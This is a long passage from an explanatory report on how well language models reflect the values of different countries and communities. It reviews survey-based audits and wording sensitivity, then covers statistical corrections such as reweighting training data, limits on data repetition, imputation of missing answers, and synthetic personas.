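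Tao and colleagues used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map instead. One axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad rebuilt the map with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers on which countries differ most. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a simpler rule that gives every component of an axis equal weight. Either way, the same calculation that places a country on the map places a model there, based on its answers.

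Other audits use a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose 24 questions produce six scores for each country. One of these is power distance, or how readily people accept unequal power:

power distance = 35(m₇ − m₂) + 25(m₂₀ − m₂₃) + constant

Here m₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, add up the absolute differences between a model's six scores and a country's, and call the alignment strong if the average difference is below 15 points. This test is sensitive to small changes in the answers, because a half-point change in the average answer to question 7 moves the power distance score by 17.5 points.

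### The lean towards the United States and similar countries

Most audits still find the lean that Tao and colleagues reported. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 66 countries and regions, and GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89), and some of its lowest scores were for Egypt and Myanmar (0.79 each). Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models and could place ten of them on the cultural map. All ten fell in the self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers.

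Luther and Brown compared the values expressed by eight models with those of six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. When no country was mentioned, five of the models came closest to the United States.

| Model | Total distance from the United States |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 |

When Luther and Brown told eight models to answer as French people would, all of them still gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of French people.

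*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models default to American answers to factual questions. The researchers wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", and put them to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 12 languages without naming a country. Some American answers are also right elsewhere (the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too), so the researchers worked out how often the American answer would be correct for speakers of each language. In languages other than English, it would be correct 26% of the time on average, but the models gave it 50% of the time.

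In 17.5% of responses, the models added the American answer to a correct local one. In another 6.5%, they replaced the local answer with the American one. These results show which country a model tends to assume when no one specifies one, though they concern facts such as phone numbers rather than values.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared five older models with countries' WEIRD traits (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). For each model, they ranked countries by similarity to its answers and by each trait, then correlated the rankings. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.42 for democracy and 0.28 for being Western. For BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.11. This is what one would expect if a wider range of text weakens a model's lean towards WEIRD countries, although BLOOM also differs from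 GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers conflicted with human rights declarations. Some models agreed, for example, that "a husband should always know where his wife is". They report that answers from less WEIRD models violated more rights, but their figures only partly support this. Under the Universal Declaration, the share of answers in violation was 11.9% for GPT-4 and 15.6% for BLOOM, but almost the same for GPT-3.5 (13.9%) and the much less WEIRD Qwen (14.0%). Under the Southeast Asian declaration, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, 16.7%. Three language models decided by majority vote which answers were violations, and they matched human judgements 91% of the time, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

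The study is more useful as a reminder that matching a country's opinions more closely doesn't always make a model better. In New Zealand, 91% of survey respondents said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. Few people would want a model to move towards the Tajik figure to make it more representative.

### Results that the amount of text doesn't explain

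Several results suggest that a shortage of text didn't cause all of these patterns, since models aren't always closest in values to the countries that write most online.

DeepSeek-R1 aligned surprisingly well with Slovakia and Mongolia, probably because the two countries hold fairly typical views, so any model with middling answers will resemble them. In Liu and colleagues' data, the average of all human answers matched both countries even more closely than DeepSeek-R1 did. Suppose 90% of people support a norm in one country, 50% in another and 10% in a third. A model that puts support at 50% matches the middle country perfectly, even if it was trained on no text from there. This explanation is simpler than the one Liu and colleagues suggest, which is that DeepSeek-R1 picked up indirect signals about the two countries from regional media or text in related languages.

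*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models described the values of different countries in similar ways, placing them all near the middle of almost every scale. The paper therefore judges a model's alignment with a country in relation to how far the model's answers depart from the global average.

This may also explain an oddity in Luther and Brown's results. Of the six countries, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 both came closest to Iran, at distances of 68 and 89, which is unexpected given the amount of Persian on the web. But Llama 3.1 was nearly as close to India (79) and France (82), and a model about equally far from three such different countries is probably somewhere between them.

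The DeepSeek models' distance from China is harder to explain away. Luther and Brown found that these models were further from China than any other model, at an average distance of more than 40 points per score. Liu and colleagues' figures for alignment with China are less extreme, but they also show no advantage for the Chinese models.

| Model | Developer's country | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
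|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| Qwen2.5 | China | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 | 0.847 |

This result is compatible with a missing-data explanation if that explanation concerns where the training text comes from rather than where the developer is based. DeepSeek may well train on much the same English web pages as its American competitors. Chinese web text is also an imperfect record of Chinese opinion, since some of it is state-scripted news. A model could be trained on a great deal of it and still give answers that differ from what people in China tell an interviewer.

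Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. For instance, the American models tended to agree that "unpaid internships should be banned", and the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six of Hofstede's scores, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people.

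That comparison counts only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, so it can't show how much they have in common. Each group was also asked in its home language. The two findings are compatible, since DeepSeek-R1 could be far from Chinese opinion overall and still lean towards it where the model differs from GPT-4.1. Although Negru and colleagues' result is good evidence that the developer or its data makes some difference, it does little to show that Chinese models represent Chinese people.

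Models that are better at a language do not always reflect its speakers' views better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then compared the balance of imagined views with real surveys. Among the Gemma models, those that were better at a language matched the surveys more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more able models were significantly worse.

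The lean towards American values also varied by language. It appeared in five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Dutch has about four times as many speakers as Danish, so language size can't explain the difference between those two. With only six models and four languages, though, a few unusual results can change the pattern.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the correlation between models' closeness to a country's values and its national income was only 0.15 to 0.18, about half the correlation with democracy. If internet access alone explained closeness, the correlation with income should be stronger, because people in rich countries are far more likely to be online. The models may have learned from a particular set of rich countries, or post-training may have favoured answers that people in democracies tend to give.

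### How much depends on the wording

Some anomalies may be noise from the format of the questions. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions from surveys in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, but the models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two auditors who listed the options in different orders could therefore match the same model's opinions to different parts of the world.

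Nguyen and Ahmad compare this noise with the differences between models. For each model and question, they calculate

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of answers when the model gets the same prompt repeatedly, σ_prompt is the spread across 30 rewordings of its instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so noise often exceeded the difference the researchers wanted to measure. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how justifiable homosexuality is, it departed from its most common answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

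These ratios are a reason to distrust claims that one model is more Confucian or more Protestant than another. They are weaker evidence against a Western lean shared by all the models, because if every model gave similar Western answers, the spread between models would be small and the ratio high, however far those answers were from the rest of the world's.

Averages over many questions also seem steadier than single answers. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's alignment scores for the 66 countries correlated at 0.966 or higher with the original scores. Changes to individual answers can cancel out over 144 questions, whereas the cultural map uses only ten. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that a model's consistency predicted its alignment much better than its language ability did. Some apparent differences in cultural alignment may therefore be differences in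 how consistently models answer.

Llama 3.1 8B always refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it on the map. An audit that drops refusals measures a model's values only on the questions it answers, which may not include the most disputed ones.

### What models know and what they assume

A model could give American answers because it knows little about other countries, or because it assumes an American setting unless told otherwise. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The Culture Within*. They wrote 9,261 everyday scenarios from published guides to 75 countries. In one, a guest hands over a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to advise the host. According to the guide for Indonesia, people there don't open gifts straight away.

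When a scenario didn't name a country, advice from three open models matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States than for other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Most of the gap therefore came from which countries the models treated as the default, and a smaller part may reflect missing information about local customs. The models' internal activity also changed least when the researchers named the United States, as if it were already the default.

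Missing-data theory predicts roughly this, because a small amount of a community's text can teach a model its customs without changing the default.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found a similar difference in newer models. They used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of country and language, from Egypt in Arabic to Canada in French. The table shows how much closer the models' answers came to people's answers than when the models were asked in English without naming a country. With that English baseline, the distance between the models' answers and people's was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

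| Model | Translated question | Told to answer as a person from the country | Asked to predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Three of the four models came closest to the population's answers when they were asked to predict a stranger's answer. They improved most on questions about religion, gender roles and work, and had more trouble with democracy and trust in institutions. The largest improvements still left most of the gap. Some gap would remain even for a perfect model, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a whole population's answers, and a single answer can't match people who disagree with each other.

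Wedgwood and colleagues found that translation alone hardly helped and made three of the models slightly worse. Liu and colleagues found that switching to the local language improved results in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Their different methods may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues asked what percentage of answers each option would get and supplied five worked examples, which may lead a model to estimate public opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues simply asked the question. Their result is more relevant to someone who writes to a chatbot in Arabic or Hindi and expects it to share local assumptions.

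### Gaps in the text, or choices made later?

Since models know more about other countries than their defaults suggest, post-training could be responsible for part of the lean. *Location Not Found* has the most direct evidence. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. In every model family, the tuned version gave more American answers. Both versions had the same pretraining, so gaps in the pretraining text can't explain the increase.

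The increase in American answers seems to be a side effect of tuning models to be helpful. Tuned models list more possible answers, and the American one is usually among them. Across models, the rise in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the rise in American ones. The longer lists also made the models fairer between countries that share a language, so that French answers dominated less over Haitian or Malian ones. Nobody has shown that the same happens with moral questions, and approving of divorce means taking a side in a way that listing several countries' tax years does not.

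Annotators are another possible cause. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that American companies often employ American crowd workers to rate answers. If these workers preferred answers that suit American norms, post-training could make a model lean towards those norms even if its training corpus were balanced. Developers also decide what a model should refuse and which principles it should follow, and these choices could make models from different countries answer more similarly.

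Comparisons between countries can't separate these causes because they occur together. The United States produces a lot of web text and is also home to many developers and annotators. Luther and Brown conclude that the lean reflects biases in the training data, but they didn't examine any training data, and their results would look the same if annotators were responsible.

The audits do support the narrower claim that models' defaults differ from majority opinion in countries such as Egypt and Myanmar, in the direction one would expect if people there were under-represented in the training text. Under-representation is therefore a plausible cause, but the audits don't measure how much of the difference would disappear if people in those countries had written as much as Americans do.

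### The people behind a national average

The human survey data in these comparisons also has gaps, because some people refuse to be interviewed and others skip questions. Wedgwood and colleagues follow the usual practice of leaving out respondents who gave no real answer, which assumes that they would have answered like everyone else. If people with an unpopular view of homosexuality or the government prefer to keep quiet, the survey overstates the size of the majority, and a model that matched it perfectly would repeat the error.

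Other ways of handling blanks can distort results more. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) replaced missing answers with zero on a scale that runs from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". This lowers the averages, although they intended to leave them unaffected. If a tenth of a country's respondents skip a question and the rest average 5, the country's score falls to 4.5. A country where people avoid talking about abortion would look more opposed to it than it is.

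Nguyen and Ahmad instead dropped every country without complete data on the ten questions, which left 88 of the 107 countries that Tao and colleagues included. Countries that no survey team has visited are missing from all of these studies.

A national average also hides disagreement within the country. In the earlier example of communities A and B, a model that estimated support for the norm at 65%, the national figure, would get a perfect score for the country but be off by 45 points for B. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that the national level is too coarse even for Denmark and the Netherlands, where language and country match unusually well.

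Recent models have some knowledge of groups within countries. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could predict the opinions of groups in Europe. In 382 cases, a group's answers differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise. The models gave the national figure in 14% to 20% of these cases. When they did predict a difference, they got its direction right 87% to 88% of the time. The study tested prediction, and models tend to predict a group's opinions better than their default answers would suggest.

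Individuals are harder for models to imitate than groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the same work questionnaires as those employees. The models' answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.79 for each simulated employee, compared with 1.19 for the real ones.

National surveys reach too few Amish people to supply even a group figure, so these audits can't show whether a model misjudges them.

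## Correcting the gap without new data: reweighting and imputation

A developer who finds that a model misrepresents some people may have no new text from them. Survey statisticians handle similar gaps in two ways. Reweighting makes the under-represented people who are in the data count for more, and imputation fills in missing answers with predicted ones. Statisticians mostly use reweighting when people are missing entirely and imputation when people skip a question.

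### How survey weights work

Inverse-probability weighting divides each person's contribution by the probability that the person ended up in the data. In the example of communities A and B, half of A's members write online, but only one in twenty of B's do. Each writer from A gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and each writer from B gets 1/0.05 = 20.

Post-stratification uses group sizes instead of probabilities. B makes up 10% of the population but 1.1% of the writers, so its writers get a weight of 10/1.1, or about 9.1. A's writers get 90/98.9, or 0.91. The ratio of the weights is ten to one, as before. If B's writers are typical of B, these weights bring the estimate down from 69.5% to the true 65%.

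Weights make an estimate less precise, because one unusual person with a large weight can move the result. A standard approximation is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 58% of the actual number of writers. For 455,000 writers that is about 263,000, which is still very large. But if there were only 1,000 writers, just 11 would come from B, and all the analyst's conclusions about B would depend on those 11 people.

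Raking is useful when the analyst knows the population totals for several traits but not how the traits combine. Suppose 50% of a corpus's writers are young city people, 20% are older city people, 20% are young rural people and 10% are older rural people. According to the census, 60% of the population live in cities and 40% are young. The analyst first scales the city and rural groups to 60% and 40%, then scales the young and older groups to 40% and 60%. The second step changes the city share to 58.4%, so the analyst repeats both steps until the shares for both traits match the census.

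### Giving some text more weight in pretraining

A developer can apply weights in training by showing the model some documents more often, or by showing them once and multiplying their loss. Pretraining pushes the model's default towards the proportions in its text, so either method pushes it towards the weighted proportions. If every writer contributed the same amount of text, the weights above would lower the model's default support for the norm from 69.5% to 65%.

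Developers rarely know which community a writer belongs to, but they usually know the language. Many use temperature sampling, which draws text from language L with probability

p(L) = |L|^(1/τ) / Σ |L′|^(1/τ)

Here |L| is the amount of text in the language, the sum runs over all languages, and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, each language keeps its original share, and higher values make the shares more equal. In one set of eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, English had 94.3% of the words, and a temperature of 1.21 lowered its share to 89.7%, according to *Equity with Efficiency* (2026).

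A temperature of about 2.05 would give community B its correct 10% if B had its own language. But a developer couldn't get that value from the formula alone, because temperature sampling reduces imbalances in the amount of text without using population figures. Two languages with equal amounts of text get equal shares, even if one has a hundred times as many speakers.

Giving small languages extra weight can make a model worse at large ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose developers tried temperature sampling and a method that limits how many times data from small languages is repeated. Raising the temperature from 1.43 to 3.33, which gives small languages more weight, lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 3.55 to 3.22 for a small language but raised it from 7.47 to 8.42 for a large one.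 The developers cared more about the large languages, so they dropped the extra weighting.

Large and small languages may compete mainly because the training budget is fixed. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages declined once English made up more than about 40%. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, performance in those languages hardly declined, even with English at 60%. A developer who can afford a longer training run may therefore be able to help small languages without removing text in large ones.

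Developers also weight sources, such as code, mathematics and web pages. *LinMix* (2026) describes training many small models on different mixtures and using their scores to predict the best mixture for a large model. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) explains DoReMi, which compares a model with a reference model and gives more weight to sources where the first model lags furthest behind. Both methods are designed to find the mixture that makes a model most capable, which may be quite different from the one that best represents a population.

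Reweighting that improves a model's performance could also reduce the influence of underrepresented communities. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes a method that multiplies each source's loss by a weight proportional to 1/√(average loss), so text that the model predicts poorly counts for less. This raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 29.7% to 46.8%. Applied to communities instead of subjects, the same rule would give less weight to people who write in a dialect unfamiliar to the model. The paper's ethics statement warns that reweighting may change the influence of biases in the data, but the study didn't evaluate this effect.

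All these pretraining studies measured how well models predict text, solve problems or write code. None measured the models' answers to survey questions, so the fall from 69.5% to 65% is a prediction from theory.

### The cost of repeating scarce text

Sampling a small community's text more often soon means repeating it. To raise B's share of a corpus from 1.1% to 10% without lengthening the training run, a developer would have to go through B's text about nine times. *Olmix* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a mixture with 40% code needs eight passes over the code if code makes up only 5% of the available data. It recommends limiting repetition when choosing the mixture.

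For years, developers treated about four passes over the data as the limit, based on experiments that repeated the whole dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found that models tolerate much more repetition when the scarce text is mixed with plenty of fresh text. In over 2,000 training runs, the best number of passes over the scarce text was often 15 to 20. Their main example was German, treated as a scarce language alongside English, and French and Swahili gave similar results.

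Each repeat is still worth less than the one before. Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of r passes through D tokens as

effective tokens = D × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

where r₁ is a constant fitted to the data. If r₁ were 15, four passes would be worth 3.7 times the original text, 20 passes 11.8 times, and 100 passes 16 times. The formula covers only the diminishing value of repeats. In practice, too many also make the model memorise the text and predict new text less well.

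Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found much lower limits. The best number of passes was around five for mathematics, and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. This may be partly because their scarce text made up at least 2.5% of the training budget before any repetition, so 20 passes would have filled half the run or more. Many of Sedova and colleagues' datasets were far smaller relative to the run, which is closer to the case of a small community's text.

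Li and colleagues also found that the best number of passes was lower for text that was harder to predict, with a correlation of −0.94 between that number and the lowest loss. Personal writing by many different people is probably harder to predict than mathematics. If the pattern holds for such writing, nine passes through B's text could be too many.

Repeating documents within a limit of this size does not help the smallest languages. For Malawi to have as many Chichewa documents per person as the United Kingdom has English ones, a developer would have to repeat the 546 labelled documents mentioned earlier about 700,000 times.

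Before repeating text, a developer could check what the filters threw away. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of an English corpus, as ranked by a quality classifier, with using a larger set that the classifier ranked slightly lower. After 30 billion tokens, the larger set gave a lower loss (2.33) than the repeated top 1% (2.80). A community's discarded pages may also be more useful than further copies of the pages that passed, and unlike those copies, they would bring in more writers.

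### Weighting the people who judge answers

Weighting is easier in preference training, because developers can record who compared the answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used such records to test whether weighting changes a model's values. The data included 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people and came from PRISM, the collection of preferences from many countries mentioned earlier.

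The researchers wanted the model to reflect adults in the United States. They designed a lottery for choosing panels of 145 people that roughly matched the population on seven traits, including religion, education and age. As in raking, they matched each trait separately. They then trained Llama models in several ways:

- on all the comparisons, without weights
- on all the comparisons, weighting each person by the chance of being chosen for a panel
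- only on the comparisons made by one panel drawn from the lottery

The weighted and panel versions also divided each person's weight by the number of comparisons they had made. Someone who made 100 comparisons therefore had no more influence than someone with the same initial weight who made ten. In pretraining, by contrast, people who write more usually have more influence.

To test the models, the researchers used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. For the largest model, it ranked the weighted version above the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the panel version above the unweighted one in 61.8%.

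This is direct evidence that reweighting people can change the values a model expresses, but the effect was small. The weighted version also gave prolific raters less influence, so it's hard to say how much of the effect came from matching the population. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the American part of the study, and an AI model was the only judge.

The panel's larger advantage is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Better representation alone therefore doesn't explain why one panel did so much better than the weights. That panel may have been a lucky draw, or training repeatedly on its 5,737 comparisons may have had a stronger effect. The researchers retrained the panel version for fewer steps so that the model changed by a similar amount overall, and it still came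 first.

A developer can give the most weight to whichever group the model serves worst, instead of weighting groups to match a population. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this by raising a group's weight when the model has a high loss on that group's preferences. On a set of opinions from different countries, the method improved results for the worst-served groups.

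This approach has a different target from post-stratification. Suppose a model must give one default answer for both A and B. The loss for the worse-served community is lowest when the model puts support for the norm at 50%, where the two losses are equal. This treats B as 40% of the population instead of 10%, and the answer would still be 50% if B were actually 1%. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this compromise by naming the group in the prompt, which lets the model learn a separate answer for each. Their results therefore concern how well a model answers for a named group, not its default values.

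*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) also trains for particular groups, in this case individual countries in PRISM. It adjusts reward models, which score answers during training, to each country's preferences. Filtering and weighting each country's comparisons helped, but the paper treats serving a minority and serving everyone as a trade-off. Even well-chosen weights may not overcome a strong preference that a model already has, since balanced data failed to do so under some of the training methods described earlier.

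### What weighting needs, and what web corpora provide

Reweighting corrects an average only if the data include someone from every group and the analyst knows how large each group is, which group each author belongs to, and which recorded traits explain why people are missing. Web corpora meet these conditions unevenly.

Reweighting cannot help a community that wrote none of the training text, even if that text includes machine translations into its language. The Amish come close to this case because most of what they write stays on paper.

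Reweighting requires knowing each group's share of the population and of the corpus. Censuses count people by age, sex and region, and often by language. Figures for other traits are harder to find. Sana and colleagues took most of their American population figures from the Census Bureau but had to use a Pew survey for religion. For the corpus, counting documents is a poor substitute for counting people when some people write far more than others.

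For websites that refuse AI crawlers, both sets of numbers are available. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers adjust their sampling to make up for differences in refusal, though they didn't test this. In their data, 58.0% of neutral news outlets block OpenAI's crawler, so each neutral outlet that remains would get a weight of 1/0.42, or about 2.4. Left-leaning outlets would get 1.2 and right-leaning ones 1.04. If outlets in the three groups publish similar amounts, this would restore the original balance of text among them.

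The adjustment for news outlets works only if neutral outlets that allow crawlers resemble those that refuse. That assumption is reasonable when a hosting platform refuses on its customers' behalf, but much weaker when people withhold their writing because of what they believe. In the earlier case, where 60% of B's writers endorse the norm but only 20% of B does, weighting still leaves the estimate at 69% because it corrects B's share of the total but still relies on B's writers to represent all its members.

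Reweighting depends on knowing which community wrote each document. Web pages seldom record who wrote them, and the region labels described earlier cover only about a quarter of documents. Labelling mistakes also weaken the correction. Suppose members of A wrote half the text labelled as B's. Support in the labelled text would be 45% instead of 20%, and the weighted national estimate would be 67.5%. The developer would believe that B now had its proper weight, but would have removed less than half of the original 4.5-point error.

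Platform, language and country are therefore the most promising traits for weighting pretraining data. Religion, class and attitudes to privacy probably have more to do with people's values, but they mostly can't be identified from a web crawl. In preference training, a developer can ask the raters about them.

### Testing the assumption about people who are missing

When people's views may affect whether they are missing from the data, an analyst can still use a sensitivity analysis to work out how much that would matter. The analyst assumes a difference in views between the people in the data and those missing from it, then calculates how the result changes as that difference grows.

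Suppose 60% of B's writers endorse the norm, and their support is δ percentage points higher than that of B's non-writers, who make up 95% of B. If A's writers are typical of A, the estimate of national support is (69 − 0.095δ)%.

| Gap between B's writers and non-writers | Support in B | National support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 69.0% |
| 20 points | 41% | 67.1% |
| 40 points | 22% | 65.2% |
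| 60 points | 3% | 63.3% |

The true gap in the example is about 42 points. The corpus contains no evidence of this, so the analyst has to use other sources to judge which gaps are plausible. A survey that included people who don't post online would be a good guide. Ruling out implausible gaps gives a narrower range than Manski's bounds, which allow for every possible answer.

Developers can also use the same calculation to find which assumption most needs checking. Half of A doesn't write online either, and those people make up 45% of the country. If their support differed from that of A's writers by only 10 points, the national figure would change by 4.5 points, slightly more than a 42-point gap in B would change it. A developer who focuses only on the small missing community could overlook a larger error in the majority.

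When opinion is closely divided, a small difference between writers and non-writers can change which side has the majority. In the earlier example, 55% of A and nobody in B endorses the second norm, and weighting lowers its support from 54.4% to 49.5%, just short of a majority. But if A's non-writers were just over one point more favourable than its writers, a majority would endorse it. Neither answer to such a question represents the country well.

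### Filling in missing survey answers

Imputation works best when people have answered some questions and skipped others. In predictive mean matching, a standard method, a statistical model predicts the missing answer from the other data about that person. The method then finds people with similar predictions who did answer, picks one at random and copies that person's real answer. Repeating this produces several completed datasets, and the differences between them help show how uncertain the result is.

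Researchers have recently tried using language models to fill in missing answers. Holtdirk and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, with over five million imputed answers. For each of 140 questions from Pew's American panel, they took 500 people, deleted half the answers and filled them in again. They deleted answers completely at random, according to political ideology (MAR), or according to the answer itself (MNAR).

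They then measured how strongly people's answers were linked to their political ideology, and compared this with the link in the complete data. The table shows the median error in the link's strength, and coverage, which is how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true value. Ideally, coverage would be about 95%.

| Method | Error, MAR | Coverage, MAR | Error, MNAR | Coverage, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
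| Leave out people with missing answers | 0.046 | 91% | 0.062 | 89% |
| Predictive mean matching | 0.047 | 95% | 0.052 | 88% |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 0.041 | 89% | 0.047 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b without examples | 0.064 | 65% | 0.049 | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 real respondents as examples | 0.044 | 88% | 0.048 | 88% |

With examples, the best language model had errors about as small as those of the statistical methods, but no smaller. It took about 15 minutes on expensive processors to do what they did in seconds. Its reliability also varied more by subject. Across the 14 surveys in the main comparison, its coverage fell as low as 76%, while that of predictive mean matching stayed at 86% or above. Race and women in leadership were two of the hardest subjects for language models.

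These errors concern the link between two answers, but a model's default values depend more on how many people hold each view. When people's absence depended on their answers, methods that learned from the remaining answers reproduced the skew. A language model given no examples wasn't exposed to those answers, and its predictions came closest to the true spread of opinion. Outside knowledge can therefore help where weighting fails. But the respondents were Americans answering Pew's questions, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what Americans think.

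Holtdirk and colleagues point out that nobody can use the incomplete data to verify a language model's outside knowledge or the assumption that absence is unrelated to the answers. They suggest using language models to generate scenarios for a sensitivity analysis. For instance, an analyst could use a model to generate a scenario in which B's non-writers are 30 points less favourable than its writers, then check how much this changes the results.

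### When a whole group's answers are missing

Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, tested a case closer to a missing community, using a survey of 946 people in Florida about preparing for Hurricane Milton in 2024. They counted people as vulnerable if they met at least two of four criteria: low income, renting, a reported health problem, and belonging to a racial minority. In the hardest test, they took 189 respondents and deleted every answer about hurricane preparation from the vulnerable people among them.

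The researchers' best method used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a typical error of 1.44 points on a five-point scale. A method based on random forests, which combine many decision trees, had an error of 1.50, and Claude without any survey data had an error of 1.68. The random-forest method was more accurate in the three easier tests. The researchers didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

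The paper gives conflicting figures for the best method's average bias in the hardest test. The figure is −0.12 in the main comparison but +0.30 in the breakdown of the method's parts, so the claim that the method's answers were nearly unbiased is uncertain.

An average bias close to zero can also hide large errors. In a test where low-income and minority respondents had more missing answers, Claude, given five randomly chosen examples, had an average bias of exactly zero. But its answers were 0.34 points too high for people who weren't vulnerable and 0.41 points too low for people who were. The best method had errors in the same directions, and its error for vulnerable people was slightly larger. Wang, Guo and McCarty recommend reporting bias separately for each group. A developer who uses imputation to represent a missing community should do the same, because the error for that community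 matters most.

Even in the hardest test, the researchers had complete answers from 757 other respondents, some of them vulnerable. Their best method gave Claude the answers of five similar people and told it how vulnerable people's answers differed on average from everyone's. In the breakdown, these two additions reduced the bias from +0.50 to +0.30. Someone trying to impute the views of people who have never answered a survey wouldn't have this information.

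### Asking a model to speak for people it never learned from

A developer with no text from B could ask a language model to write as B's members would, then train on the results. Synthetic text can change a model's values, as the experiments with stories about well-behaved AI showed. But the writing model's depiction of B depends on its own training data. If A wrote most of that data, the new documents contain A's impression of B, and the next model learns that impression as though it came from B.

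Generating more of this text doesn't make it more accurate. Suppose a model portrays 45% of B as endorsing the norm, when the true figure is 20%. An analyst who generates 10,000 imaginary members of B and treats them as a random sample will report roughly 45%, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin accounts for random variation in the model's output, but not for the 25-point error in how it portrays B.

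Simulated members of a group also tend to be too similar. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that models both misportray identity groups and understate the variety within them. The simulated Lithuanian employees also varied less than the real ones. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) compared models with 80 World Values Survey respondents from each country and found that closer agreement with a country's values meant less variety within it. For a community like the Amish, a hundred invented letters could all give the same reason for refusing a telephone, omitting disagreements between church districts or between a mother and her teenage son.

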